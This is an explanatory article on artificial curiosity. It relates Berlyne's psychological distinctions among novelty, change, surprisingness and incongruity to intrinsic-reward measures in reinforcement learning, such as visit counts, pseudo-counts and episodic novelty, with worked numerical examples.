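# Measuring novelty, change, surprisingness and incongruity for artificial curiosity

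## Berlyne's theory of curiosity and what an agent needs to use it

Artificial curiosity is a branch of machine learning in which programs seek out experiences because they are interesting, whether or not those experiences help them reach a set goal. To do this, a program needs a numerical measure of how interesting something is. *Computational Curiosity* (Wu, 2015) describes a word-learning robot that Ogino and colleagues presented in 2006. A caregiver names objects, and the robot has to match each name to the object's appearance. The robot scores each object by multiplying two numbers. The first is high if the robot has seldom seen the object's visual features, and the second is high if those features are not yet associated with another word. The robot then learns about the object with the highest score. If a cup gets 0.2 and 0.1, a ball 0.2 and 0.9, and a brush 0.9 and 0.8, their scores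 are 0.02, 0.18 and 0.72, so the robot learns about the brush. Ogino's group found that using this score sped up the robot's learning.

An agent is any program or robot that receives information and acts on it. A curiosity score ranks the things an agent could attend to when the task itself gives no reason to prefer one of them. This happens often. A robot may go for long stretches without feedback on its work, and a classifier may have more examples than it can learn from or than people can label. *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (Sun, Qian and Miao, 2022) surveys the use of such scores in reinforcement learning, recommendation and classification. A stimulus is whatever the agent receives at one moment, such as a camera image, a position in a game or a training example.

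The 0.72 comes from comparing the brush with what the robot has already seen and learned, so a robot that had spent the morning among brushes would compute a lower score for it. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne built a theory of human and animal curiosity on comparisons of this kind, and much of the machine learning work still uses his vocabulary.

### Stimulus selection, exploration and arousal

Berlyne (1924–1976) was born in England, wrote his doctoral thesis on human curiosity, and taught at the University of Toronto for the last fourteen years of his life. Psychologists before him had mostly studied response selection, in which the experimenter presents one standard stimulus and records what the subject does. According to Wu, Berlyne turned to stimulus selection, in which several conspicuous stimuli arrive at once and the experimenter wants to know which one the subject will respond to.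 In one experiment, people looked at pairs of animal drawings for ten trials of ten seconds. One side showed the same drawing every time, and the other showed a different one each time. *Curiosidad y exploracion* (Berlyne, 1970), the Spanish version of a 1966 survey article in *Science*, reports that subjects spent less and less time looking at the repeated drawing and more and more looking at the changing one.

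People looked at both drawings, though neither was of any use to them. This was hard to explain with the theories of motivation of the 1930s and 1940s, in which behaviour served hunger, sex or the avoidance of pain, or worked to keep excitation as low as possible. Some animal behaviour was just as hard to explain. A hungry rat may inspect something new before it eats, and monkeys in a closed box have worked for up to nineteen hours on end to open a door and see the next room.

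Berlyne saw two biological reasons for exploration. The first is missing information. The brain has to choose one response and suppress its rivals, and when it lacks the facts to choose, it rewards the animal for finding them. Berlyne called the resulting behaviour specific exploration, because it aims at the source that can supply the missing information, and kept the word "curiosity" for the uncomfortable state that drives it. The second is that a nervous system works best with a certain amount of stimulation, so an animal with too little looks for more, whatever its source or content. This is diversive exploration, which Berlyne thought had motives other than curiosity.

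An experiment on repeated viewing supports the distinction. Subjects saw two figures, one more complex than the other, and then chose which to see again. They tended to choose the more complex figure after viewing the pair for a second or less, and the simpler one after three seconds or more. Berlyne thought that a brief look leaves curiosity unsatisfied, most of all about the complex figure, while a longer look satisfies most of it, so the choice then depends on something closer to taste. Later writers have used the word "curiosity" more loosely. Wu writes of "diversive curiosity", as do the psychologists Litman and Spielberger, though Schmitt and Lahroodi objected in 2008 that curiosity always has a particular object. Berlyne would probably have classed much of what machine learning researchers call curiosity as diversive exploration, because an agent rewarded for any unfamiliar stimulus,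 from any source, has no particular gap in its information to fill.

Berlyne also divided curiosity by its goal. Perceptual curiosity tends to arise from new, surprising, very complex or ambiguous stimuli, and contact with the stimulus reduces it. Epistemic curiosity is a motive to acquire knowledge, in the form of ideas that can guide later behaviour, and reading, asking or thinking may satisfy it. When Berlyne's group gave people a list of questions about invertebrates and asked which ones they most wanted answered, the favourites included questions about the better-known animals. A simple preference for novelty would not predict this, but Berlyne had predicted it because he thought a familiar concept calls up more and stronger associations, which then conflict with one another.

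Berlyne described how strongly a stimulus affects an organism in terms of arousal, which is how awake, alert or excited the organism is at a given moment. Experimenters can record arousal from the skin, muscles, breathing, circulation, pupil width and the brain's electrical activity.

Berlyne came to link arousal and exploration partly by accident. In one of his experiments, some rats lived next to a room full of noisy counting machines, while the rest lived somewhere quieter. The rats could press a bar to brighten a light or sound a buzzer for a second. Rats from the quiet room pressed more for a novel stimulus, and rats from the noisy place pressed more for a familiar one. Berlyne proposed that the noise had already raised the second group's arousal, that a novel stimulus raises it more than a familiar one, and that animals find a moderate rise the most rewarding, which is the inverted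 U of the Wundt curve. A later experiment tested this with methamphetamine. Over a fifteen-minute session, rats on the drug pressed on average 9.0 times for a familiar change of light and 3.9 times for a novel one, while rats on salt water pressed 4.8 and 11.7 times. The drug experiment is stronger evidence than the noisy room because Berlyne had stated the prediction beforehand. Its results also make the theory harder to copy into a machine, because the appeal of a stimulus depended on the animal's condition as well as on the stimulus, and a score that an agent computes from stimuli alone omits the agent's condition.

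### The collative variables

Berlyne sorted the properties of stimuli that influence exploration into three groups. Psychophysical properties, such as colour, brightness and loudness, follow from the physical energy of the stimulus. Ecological properties, such as the smell of food, link the stimulus to something good or bad for the organism. Berlyne called the third group collative because these properties all depend on the collation, or comparison, of information from different elements, whether the elements lie in the past, in the present or in different parts of one scene. For example, a microphone can measure how loud a sound is, but measuring how new it is also requires some record of earlier sounds. Oudeyer and Kaplan's *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* quotes at length the 1965 passages in which Berlyne explains the term. He considered collative properties by far the most important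 group for specific exploration.

The main collative variables are novelty, uncertainty, conflict and complexity. Berlyne listed change, surprisingness and incongruity as supplementary to novelty, because they often accompany it and each may affect exploration in its own way. Novelty is how little a stimulus resembles what the agent has met before. Change is how much a stimulus differs from the one just before it. Surprisingness is how far a stimulus departs from what earlier stimuli led the agent to expect. Incongruity is how far one part of a stimulus departs from what its other parts lead the agent to expect. Berlyne's example of incongruity was a "two-headed lady".

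Change, surprisingness and incongruity are not merely weaker forms of novelty, even though they are called "supplementary". Berlyne's group recorded a stronger bodily reaction to surprising stimuli than to equally novel but unsurprising ones, so surprisingness must have an effect beyond that of novelty.

Uncertainty is the difficulty of choosing one interpretation of a stimulus, or one response to it, when several are about equally likely. Conflict is the degree to which a stimulus evokes incompatible responses. It grows with the number of those responses, their strength, how close they are in strength and how incompatible they are. Complexity is the amount of variety within a stimulus. It rises with the number of distinguishable elements and the differences among them, and falls when the agent perceives several elements as one unit.

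Berlyne's list of variables changed between 1965, when the examples included ambiguity and indistinctiveness, and the 1966 article, which omits both words and adds variability. Berlyne favoured the hypothesis that one of the variables, conflict between incompatible reactions in the nervous system, lies behind the effects of all the others. Machine learning has mostly not followed Berlyne in this. Wu's table of computational models has entries for novelty, surprise, uncertainty, change and complexity, but none for conflict or incongruity. Conflict may be absent because a program that only scores stimuli has no competing responses.

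### Two senses of stimulus intensity

The phrase "stimulus intensity" means different things in the psychology and machine learning literature, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. In the 1965 passage, Berlyne lists it with colour and pitch as something that can influence exploration but matters less than the collative properties. He means physical intensity, such as brightness or loudness. Sun and colleagues use the same phrase for a quantity that an agent computes from one or more collative variables, and Wu calls much the same quantity the "stimulation level". When a fire alarm rings for the hundredth time in a day, its intensity in Berlyne's sense is unchanged, but its intensity in the later sense may be close to zero because it is no longer new or surprising.

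From here on, stimulus intensity has the later meaning, the total stimulation computed from one or more collative variables. Berlyne's nearest term is arousal potential, which is broader because loudness and biological importance also contribute to it. In his theory of aesthetic preference, which Martindale and colleagues tested in seven experiments, the determinants of arousal potential add up to a single total, so when one goes up, people prefer lower levels of the others.

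### What the agent needs

Much of the work on artificial curiosity uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal called the reward. At each step the agent is in some state, which for the word-learning robot might consist of the objects on the table and the direction of its camera. The agent takes an action, such as turning the camera to the left, and then receives a reward. The rule by which it picks an action in each state is its policy. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase the total reward it can expect in the future.

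A reward is sparse when it is zero at almost every step. If a robot that knows no words is rewarded only for naming an object correctly, it may act for thousands of steps without a reward and have no way to learn which actions were better than others. An intrinsic reward is one the agent computes from its own experience, at every step if necessary, and the agent can learn from it alongside the task's reward or in its place. A curiosity score can serve as this reward. The robot that turned its camera to the brush would receive 0.72, and its policy would shift towards similar turns. Ogino's robot uses the score more simply, by picking the object that currently scores highest. A measure that works well for choosing objects this way may not work well as a reward for learning, and vice versa.

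Oudeyer and Kaplan complain that roboticists often confuse "intrinsic" with "internal". A child who does homework to get a good job later has an internal but extrinsic motive, because the child wants the job and not the homework. For robots, Oudeyer and Kaplan call a reward intrinsic only if it does not depend on what any particular sensor measures. A reward for keeping the battery full is not intrinsic, even though the robot computes it internally, because it presupposes that one particular sensor measures energy. A reward for surprising situations, whatever they are, is intrinsic because it depends only on how the sensor values compare with one another and with the robot's expectations.

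To make such comparisons, the agent has to keep something from its past. It may keep a memory, either a store of earlier stimuli or a summary such as a tally. It may also keep a predictive model, which gives a value or a probability for what the agent expects to observe. The agent can use a memory to detect novelty and a predictive model to detect surprise. As Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) write in *Novelty or Surprise?*, "Something can be unanticipated without being un-experienced." A brush that the robot has seen a hundred times on the table is not new when it turns up in the refrigerator, but a predictive model would have given it a very low probability of being there. A predictive model also doesn't have to search through old experiences to produce its expectation. In a neural network, for example, training has already condensed those experiences into connection strengths, and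 the network computes a prediction from the current input alone.

An expectation can be a single value, such as the brightness of the next image, or a probability distribution, which gives each possible outcome a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Berlyne used something similar to a distribution to study epistemic curiosity. Subjects read literary quotations, each with the names of two or three possible authors and the number of schoolteachers, out of a hundred, who had supposedly picked each one. If 90 teachers picked one author and 10 the other, a subject who trusted them would give the two authors probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

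Entropy turns a distribution into one number for how uncertain it leaves the agent. For possibilities with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_n$ the formula is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and the unit is the bit. The ninety-ten split has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. An even split between two authors has exactly 1 bit, and an even split among three has about 1.58. Berlyne's subjects were more curious about quotations with three candidates than with two, and more curious the more evenly the teachers' votes fell, so their curiosity rose with both of the things that raise entropy. The probabilities in question are the subject's own, and for that reason Berlyne spoke of subjective uncertainty. A reader who recognises the quotation gives the right author a probability of 1, and for that reader the entropy is zero, however the teachers voted.

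## Deciding what a stimulus is compared with

The easiest way to tell novelty, change, surprisingness and incongruity apart is to ask what the agent compares the stimulus with in each case. The answer also determines what the agent needs to make the comparison.

| Variable | What the agent compares the stimulus with | What the agent needs | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Its memory of earlier stimuli | A memory, and a measure of how alike two stimuli are | A shopper sees a kind of fruit for the first time |
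| Change | The stimulus just before | A copy of the last stimulus, and a measure of difference | The hum of a refrigerator stops |
| Surprisingness | A forecast made from earlier stimuli | A predictive model that runs forward in time | A driver presses the unlock button and the car door stays locked |
| Incongruity | The other parts of the same stimulus | A predictive model that works out one part from the rest | A playing card shows a black four of hearts |

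One event can score high on one variable and zero on another. When a refrigerator's hum stops, the change is large, but there is no novelty because a quiet kitchen is familiar. There is also little surprise if the motor stops every twenty minutes, because a good forecast includes the stop. When an alarm clock fails to ring, the bedroom sounds exactly as it did a minute earlier, so the change is zero, but someone lying awake waiting for the alarm is surprised.

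All four variables depend partly on the past, which can make the test look less clear than it is. A black four of hearts looks odd only to someone who has seen ordinary cards. But the test concerns what raises the expectation at the moment of comparison, not where the agent's general knowledge came from. With the car door, the earlier press of the button raises the expectation. With the card, the heart shapes make the viewer expect red, and they are on the same card as the black that violates that expectation.

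The card comes from a 1949 experiment by the psychologists Bruner and Postman, described in Knight's 1970 doctoral thesis, *Incongruity*. Bruner and Postman showed students ordinary playing cards mixed with cards whose colour they had reversed, and measured how long an exposure each student needed to recognise a card. Students needed longer for the reversed cards, but the difference shrank as they saw more of them. This suggests that people learn what to expect within a single stimulus, and revise those expectations. Knight points out that a student may have recognised a card but hesitated to report something so odd, so the exposure times may reflect reluctance to report as much as difficulty in seeing.

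### Berlyne's own wording

The table is neater than Berlyne's text. Knight quotes a sentence from Berlyne's 1960 book *Conflict, Arousal, and Curiosity* that gives the comparison behind each collative variable it lists. Novelty and change share one comparison, "between a present stimulus and stimuli that have been experienced previously". Surprisingness is a comparison "between stimuli and expectations". Complexity, conflict and uncertainty have their own comparisons, but the sentence does not mention incongruity. In the 1965 passage that Oudeyer and Kaplan reprint, Berlyne groups surprisingness and incongruity as cases where what the organism perceives disagrees with what it expected.

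Berlyne grouped novelty with change, and surprisingness with incongruity. Novelty and change differ in how far back the comparison reaches. A traffic light that has gone from red to green thousands of times changes completely at each switch, but it is not novel to people who live nearby.

Surprisingness and incongruity differ in timing. According to Barto and colleagues, Berlyne spoke of incongruity when a stimulus creates an expectation that other stimuli present at the same moment fail to meet, and he treated this as a special case of surprise in which no time passes. The rest of the "two-headed lady", for example, leads the viewer to expect one head. Connolly's 1969 master's thesis, *The Effects of Stimulus Incongruity on Children's Looking Time*, paraphrases Berlyne's 1960 book in almost the same way, but adds that the elements that fail to meet the expectation may also come "in close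 succession". Similarly, Barto and colleagues report that Berlyne admitted a viewer might look at the parts of an incongruous picture one after another, in which case some time does pass.

Connolly paraphrases novelty as a combination of incongruity, change and surprisingness. This is harder to accept, because a locked car door would then have some novelty whenever the driver expected it to open, even though every driver has come across a locked door before. Wu avoids this problem by treating the three as variables that often accompany novelty.

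### Where the later surveys differ from Berlyne

Wu defines incongruity as an expectation that is "not met by the same stimulus", which is close to Berlyne's definition. Wu's example is a person who is used to getting birthday gifts and gets none this year. By Berlyne's test this is surprise, because the expectation comes from earlier birthdays and goes unmet as the day passes. The example could count as incongruity if the whole birthday were a single stimulus, with the date as one part and the missing gifts as another. But then any surprise could become an incongruity, because one could always extend the stimulus to include whatever raised the expectation. For example, the press of the unlock button and the locked door would also be one stimulus.

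The same confusion is older than Wu's book. Knight describes a 1967 study by Haywood and Wachs, who used "incongruity" for the absence of a shock where a rat had earlier received one. Knight comments that this is probably a better definition of surprise. As in the birthday example, something expected does not happen.

Sun and colleagues distinguish surprisingness from incongruity differently. Given a stimulus X, surprisingness occurs when the agent expects Y to follow but Z occurs instead, and incongruity occurs when the agent expects Y not to occur but it does. Berlyne's distinction depends on whether X and Y arrive together, but these definitions do not. The two-headed lady is incongruous under the second definition, with the body as X and the extra head as Y, but so is a hairbrush in a refrigerator, with the opening of the door as X and the brush as Y.

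There is a further problem, which is that an agent with a single probability model cannot tell the two definitions apart. Suppose that after X exactly one of several outcomes can occur, and call the one that does occur $o$. The model gives each possible outcome $y$ a probability $P(y \mid X)$, read as "the probability of $y$ given X". Because these probabilities add up to 1,

$$\sum_{y \neq o} P(y \mid X) = 1 - P(o \mid X)$$

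The left side is how strongly the agent expected something other than $o$, which Sun and colleagues call surprisingness. The right side is how strongly the agent expected $o$ not to occur, which they call incongruity. For example, an agent presses a light switch, and its model gives a probability of 0.95 that the lamp lights and 0.05 that it stays dark. The lamp stays dark. Surprisingness is 0.95 because the agent expected light to that degree, and incongruity is also 0.95 because the agent expected the lamp not to stay dark to the same degree. Measuring both with surprisal also gives equal values, about 4.3 bits, because surprisal depends only on the probability of what happened.

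On a strict reading, surprisingness in this sense requires the agent to have expected one particular Y. If the switch lights one of ten coloured lamps at random, the agent expects no particular colour, but it gives each lamp a 0.9 probability of staying off. Only the definition of incongruity would then apply, and it would apply at every press. The two definitions do separate cases with a single most likely outcome from cases without one, but this is a difference in how the model spreads its probabilities, which entropy already measures.

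The two definitions can also give different results when more than one outcome can occur at once. For example, someone goes to a party expecting a cake and no clown, and finds a cake and a clown. Nothing is surprising in Sun and colleagues' sense, because everything the person expected to see is there, but so is something the person had ruled out. In this case the definitions distinguish an intrusion from an omission, which could be useful. The distinction disappears if the model treats each combination (cake and clown, cake alone, and so on) as one outcome.

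The other condition is that there is only one model. Barto and colleagues describe a case with two, from a study of laughter by Huron. In a comic piece written under the name P.D.Q. Bach, the composer Peter Schickele quotes a well-known theme from a Beethoven symphony but replaces Beethoven's ending with a banal one, and the audience laughs at the switch. Huron puts the probability of Beethoven's continuation in Western music generally at less than 0.007, while the banal ending is common. The banal ending is therefore very unlikely given the listeners' knowledge of this symphony but likely given their knowledge of music in general, so anyone measuring surprise has to specify which model makes the forecast.

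In discussing reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues mostly drop the distinction themselves and treat surprisingness and incongruity together as deviation from the agent's beliefs, measured for instance by prediction error. But they keep a separate heading for incongruity. Because Berlyne's terms are used inconsistently, one kind of reward they list there has been classed elsewhere as surprise and as novelty. In 2004 Barto, Singh and Chentanez proposed rewarding an agent for salient events, such as a light or music switching on, in proportion to how unlikely they were under its model. Wu files this line of work under surprise, together with other rewards based on prediction error. Oudeyer and Kaplan cite the 2004 work as an example of what they call "predictive novelty motivation".

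By the comparison test, the reward measures only surprisingness, because the agent compares the event with a forecast made from the state it was in just before. Someone who looks up incongruity in the survey by Sun and colleagues will therefore not find a measure of it in Berlyne's sense, since the only rewards listed there under incongruity alone are the ones for salient events. Oudeyer and Kaplan describe rewards that compare several sensor channels at the same moment, as a measure of incongruity should. However, those rewards measure how strongly the channels vary together and ignore what the agent has learned to expect, so they do not measure incongruity either.

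### The case for separating novelty and surprise

Barto and colleagues argue that calling a surprise reward "novelty" does harm, even though most new things are also unexpected. Their first reason is that agents detect the two differently. To detect novelty, an agent searches its memory for the stimulus and fails to find a close enough match. To detect surprise, it must first form a prediction and then observe something that violates it. Novelty depends on the content of the observation, while surprise depends only on whether the observation differs from the prediction. An agent can also compare a stimulus with its memories at any moment, whereas a prediction usually concerns a particular time, such as the second after the driver presses the button.

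The brush in the refrigerator is surprising but not novel, and so are the odd sounds in a common type of experiment. Subjects hear a series of identical tones occasionally interrupted by another sound, such as a cow's moo. Neuroscientists call the brain's response to the moo a response to "contextual novelty". Barto and colleagues object to the name because the subjects had heard cows before but had no reason to expect one after a row of tones.

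It is less clear whether a stimulus can be novel without being surprising. Barto and colleagues accept that surprise often, and perhaps always, accompanies novelty. An agent that constantly predicts what comes next cannot have predicted something it has never met, so the new thing must violate whatever it did predict. They leave the question open because it depends on whether animals are always expecting something. For a program, the answer depends on whether the predictive model runs at every step and how detailed its forecasts are, both of which can be checked. If a museum robot forecasts the exact image in front of its camera, every unfamiliar painting will surprise it. If it forecasts only that the next object on the wall will be a painting, it can meet many new paintings without surprise.

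Novelty and surprise also call for different responses. According to Barto and colleagues, novelty typically helps an agent form new representations, while surprise helps it improve its predictions. A robot that meets an unknown fruit needs to store what the fruit looks like, but one that finds a familiar brush in the refrigerator should revise its prediction of where brushes are found.

Barto and colleagues disagree with machine learning most directly about probability. Engineers often use "novelty detection" for a method that estimates how probable each possible input is and flags the improbable ones, which are the inputs with high surprisal. Barto and colleagues think the method may work well, but they object to the name for two reasons. First, an improbable event need not be new. If something striking happened once, a model may give it a low probability of happening again, but a person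 who remembers it vividly will find it familiar. Second, the method assumes the agent can represent every possible input in advance. This may hold for the pixels of a camera, but an animal can encounter something that fits none of its existing categories.

The example of the remembered event is weaker than it looks because it treats novelty as a yes-or-no matter. Berlyne's novelty has degrees, and it falls the more often and the more recently the organism has met similar stimuli. A bear that someone saw in the garden once, ten years ago, would still be fairly novel if it came back. A better example is an event that is rare but has happened many times. A forty-year-old has had forty birthdays, but a model that ignores the calendar gives a birthday a probability of only 1/365, or about 0.003, on any given day. That probability alone would make the day look new, although a count of past birthdays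 would correctly make it familiar.

More recent work in psychology supports keeping the words apart. In *Breaking down (and moving beyond) novelty as a trigger of curiosity*, Liquin and Lombrozo (2024) criticise a theory by Ivancovsky and colleagues that uses "novelty" as a general term for incongruity, unexpectedness, complexity and uncertainty. Liquin and Lombrozo argue that these differ by definition and lead to different predictions about curiosity. In their example, a neighbour puts up a flag you have never seen, and you wonder what it stands for but forget to look it up. The next day the flag is no longer new, but you still don't know what it means. Your curiosity should fall if novelty alone drives it and stay the same if uncertainty alone does.

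Suppose the flag flies every day for a year, and then one morning the pole is bare. The bare pole is familiar from before the flag went up, so its novelty is low. But the change is large, and so is the surprise for anyone who expected to see the flag.

Barto and colleagues caution that their distinction between novelty and surprise depends on the mechanism, so an experimenter who doesn't know what mechanism the brain is using cannot say for certain which of the two a response is to. This is a serious limit for neuroscience but a minor one for artificial agents, because their designers can read the code and see whether a number came from a memory or from a forecast.

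### Combinations of familiar parts

Stimuli that combine familiar parts in an unfamiliar way are the hardest to classify. Berlyne called a stimulus relatively novel when its features are familiar but their combination is not, and absolutely novel when some of the features are themselves new. A black four of hearts is relatively novel to most people and also incongruous, but not every relatively novel stimulus is incongruous. If someone has never seen a certain green hat worn with a certain red scarf, the outfit is relatively novel to them, but it is hardly incongruous because the hat gave them no reason to expect a scarf of another colour.

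Neuroscientists use "associative novelty" for responses to new combinations of items, and Barto and colleagues suggest two ways the brain might produce these responses. One item may prompt the brain to recall the items that usually go with it and detect a mismatch with those present. They regard this mismatch as close to Berlyne's incongruity. Or the brain may store whole combinations as single units, search for the current one and fail to find it, which is novelty. Both may happen together.

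An engineer can choose between these mechanisms. A program that stores pictures of whole cards and searches for the closest match will rate the black four of hearts as novel the first time and less novel each time after. A program that predicts a card's colour from its suit will rate the card as incongruous for as long as nearly all the hearts it is shown are red.

Knight's experiment tested whether people distinguish incongruity from novelty. Knight took ten drawings of living and nonliving things and altered each in four ways, by removing a part, misplacing it, replacing it with a wrong one, or both replacing and misplacing it. Each of the 240 students rated all seventy drawings on one scale, such as incongruity or unfamiliarity. They rated the drawings with a part both wrong and misplaced the most incongruous and those with a missing part the least. Ratings of incongruity rose and fell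 with ratings of unfamiliarity, but Knight also found some evidence that incongruous figures are more than novel. Because the ratings depend on how students understood the words as well as on the drawings, they show that students use the two words somewhat differently, but not what the students compared each drawing with.

Knight objects to calling a drawing "incongruous" because the word refers to the viewer's expectation, which the experimenter can only guess. The objection is weaker for an artificial agent, whose expectation is a number the experimenter can read directly.

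### The definitions used from here on

From here on, the four words are used as the table defines them, and novelty is a matter of degree, as in Berlyne. In Connolly's paraphrase of Berlyne, change depends on the speed of the difference as well as its size. An agent that receives stimuli at a fixed rate accounts for speed automatically, because a faster change makes a larger difference from one step to the next.

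It is better to separate surprisingness from incongruity by time, as Berlyne does, than to follow Sun and colleagues, mainly because their two definitions describe the same quantity. Berlyne's division also makes clear which models an agent needs. Surprisingness requires a model that predicts the present from the past, while incongruity requires one that predicts one part of the present stimulus from another, and an agent can have either model without the other.

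One drawback is that someone has to decide how much counts as one stimulus. Suppose a robot looks at a poster of the two-headed lady. If its camera takes in the whole poster at once, the second head conflicts with the rest of the image, and the robot measures incongruity. If the camera pans slowly across the poster, the second head comes into view after the robot has predicted an empty background, and the robot measures surprisingness. The same choice arises with text, since a program can read a sentence all at once or word by word.

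## Measuring novelty

Berlyne gave three criteria for novelty. A stimulus is less novel the more often an agent has met it, the more recently the agent last met it, and the more it resembles other stimuli the agent has met. Few formulas capture all three, and leaving one out can reverse which of two stimuli is rated more novel. Suppose a robot saw a red cup fifty times last year and a blue cup once, a minute ago. The blue cup is more novel if only frequency matters, but the red cup is more novel if only recency matters.

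Berlyne also classified novelty by how long a stimulus has been absent. According to Barto and colleagues, a stimulus has complete novelty if the organism has never met it, long-term novelty if it has been absent for some days, and short-term novelty if it has been absent for a few minutes. Wu instead uses "short-term novelty" for a stimulus the organism has met in the last few minutes, which fits the recency criterion badly. In a program, the kind of novelty a score detects depends on how far back the memory goes. An agent with a five-minute memory treats a stimulus as new if it last met it more than five minutes ago, while an agent that remembers everything detects only complete novelty.

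Whether a stimulus can be absolutely novel, with features the agent has never encountered, depends on how the agent describes it. Berlyne thought that even the strangest drawing consists of lines, angles and curves that an adult has seen many times. Similarly, each pixel in a camera image takes one of a fixed set of brightness values, and once the camera has produced all of them, no later image is absolutely novel at the level of pixels. An agent that describes scenes by the names of the objects in them can still encounter an object it has no name for.

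### Counting visits

The most direct measure of frequency is a tally of the agent's visits to each state. If $N$ is the tally for the current state, the usual intrinsic reward is

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where the designer chooses the constant $a$. With $a = 1$ the reward is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The square root comes from statistics. The uncertainty of an average over $N$ samples shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the reward falls at the same rate as the agent's uncertainty about what the state leads to. A faster fall can do harm. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that no reward that falls as fast as $1/N$ can guarantee nearly optimal behaviour, because the agent explores too little.

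If the program reads the count before adding the current visit, a new state has $N = 0$ and the formula divides by zero. Bellemare and colleagues add 0.01 to the count and set $a$ to 0.05, so the bonus is 0.5 for a new state and about 0.05 for a state visited once before.

Counting visits to each state ignores how recent those visits were and how similar the states are to one another. Ignoring similarity is the worse fault in practice, because a camera image almost never repeats exactly. A slight change in the light makes a familiar room count as a state with no visits, so nearly every state earns the same reward, whether or not the place is new.

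*#Exploration* (2016) uses hashing to turn each state into a code, and counts codes instead of states. The program describes each state as a list of numbers and draws $k$ random planes through that space once, at the start. It records which side of each plane the state lies on, and these $k$ results form the code. States with the same code share one tally. Two states at an angle of 18 degrees to each other fall on the same side of any one plane with probability 0.9. With 16 planes they share the whole code with probability $0.9^{16}$, or about 0.19, and with 64 planes they almost never do. With a larger $k$, two states must therefore generally be more alike to count as one. Two states either share a tally or have no effect on each other's, so the method does not register degrees of similarity.

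### Pseudo-counts

Bellemare and colleagues recover a graded count from a probability model. Their density model gives each possible state a probability based on the states the agent has met so far. It ignores their order, so it acts as a memory and makes no forecast of the next state. Let $p$ be the probability the model gives a state just before the agent observes it, and $p'$ the probability it gives the same state just after training on that one observation. Now suppose the model's probabilities came from a tally, with $N'$ visits to this state among $n'$ observations. One more visit would add 1 to both numbers, so

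$$p = \frac{N'}{n'}, \qquad p' = \frac{N' + 1}{n' + 1}$$

The first equation gives $n' = N'/p$. Putting this into the second gives $p'(N'/p + 1) = N' + 1$, and solving for $N'$ gives the pseudo-count:

$$N' = \frac{p(1 - p')}{p' - p}$$

If an agent has seen a state in 2 of 10 observations and its model's probabilities are the observed frequencies, then $p = 0.2$, and after one more visit $p' = 3/11$. The numerator of $N'$ is $0.2 \times 8/11$ and the denominator is $3/11 - 2/10 = 8/110$, so $N' = 2$, the true count.

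The formula becomes useful when the model generalises. Suppose a robot has never seen a particular brush, but its model gives the brush a probability of 0.05 because it looks like other brushes. If the probability rises to 0.07 after training on the brush, $N'$ is about 2.3, and the robot treats the brush as if it had already seen it a little over twice.

Pseudo-counts also give the right answer for the forty-year-old's birthday, which is improbable on any given day but not new. The first forty birthdays fall on 40 of 14,600 days, so a model that tallies days assigns a birthday probability $p = 40/14{,}600$. After one more birthday, this rises to $p' = 41/14{,}601$, and the formula gives a pseudo-count of exactly 40.

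In practice, programs work with logarithms because the probability of a whole image is too small to store. The difference between the logarithms of $p'$ and $p$ is the prediction gain, $PG$, which Bellemare and colleagues also tie to information gain through a bound. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) uses the approximation

$$N' \approx \frac{1}{e^{PG} - 1}$$

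which is good only when $p'$ is close to zero. For the state seen 2 times in 10 it gives 2.75.

Training the density model on a state must raise that state's probability. If the probability falls, $N'$ is negative, and if it doesn't change, $N'$ is infinite. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which uses a neural network called PixelCNN as the density model, adds that the theory requires the model's learning rate to fall over time. Suppose instead that each observation of a state moves its probability a fixed fraction $r$ of the way to 1, so $p' = p + r(1 - p)$. Then $N' = p(1 - r)/r$. With $p = 0.2$ and $r = 0.1$, the pseudo-count is 1.8, and it stays at 1.8 as long as the agent keeps meeting the state a fifth of the time, so the reward never fades. Such a model also gives recent states more weight, so when the agent stops meeting a state, $p$ falls and the reward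 for that state recovers. A designer could use this effect deliberately to reward states the agent hasn't met recently.

Bellemare and colleagues tested their pseudo-counts on the Atari game *Freeway*, in which the player steers a chicken across a road. Their agent alternately waited and moved up, for 250,000 frames at a time. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew in proportion to real crossings. It also rose slightly during a later waiting period, because the images of the starting position and the far side are largely the same. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, which by the end were about 140,000 for the starting position and 1,285 for the far side. They are therefore better suited to ranking states than to estimating how often each was visited.

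### Habituation and episodic memory

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, followed by recovery when the stimulus is absent. A simple version keeps a novelty value for each kind of stimulus, starting at 1. The value halves each time the stimulus appears and closes a tenth of its gap to 1 at each step without the stimulus. After three appearances in a row, it is 0.125. It recovers to about 0.69 after ten steps without the stimulus and about 0.89 after twenty. A reward of $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of appearances, would be 0.58 after three appearances and would not recover.

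Habituation captures frequency and recency, but a separate method is needed to group stimuli of the same kind. In the game characters that Wu describes, Merrick and Maher use a self-organising map for this. The map is a grid of typical examples, and each new stimulus moves the closest example and its neighbours on the grid slightly towards itself. Each example has its own habituating number. The characters' stimuli are differences between the current state and the previous one, so the score measures how novel a change is.

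A cruder way to include recency is to empty the memory regularly. Reinforcement learning usually proceeds in episodes, such as single games, and an episodic measure compares a stimulus only with earlier ones from the same episode. *Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann et al., 2020) argues that an agent needs such a measure because a lifelong count soon leaves no reward for walking through the first room, even if unexplored rooms lie beyond it. With an episodic memory, the first room is new again in every game, so the agent is again rewarded for walking through it.

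Badia and colleagues also use lifelong novelty, multiplying the episodic reward by a factor that is at most 5 for observations that are rare over the agent's whole life and falls to 1 as they become familiar. Because the factor never goes below 1, it never reduces the episodic reward. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes another combination, NovelD, which rewards a step only if the new state has higher lifelong novelty than the last one and the agent has not yet visited it in the episode. If a corridor has a novelty of 0.2 and the room beyond it 0.9, entering the room earns 0.7, and going back and entering again in the same episode earns nothing.

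### Distance from what the agent remembers

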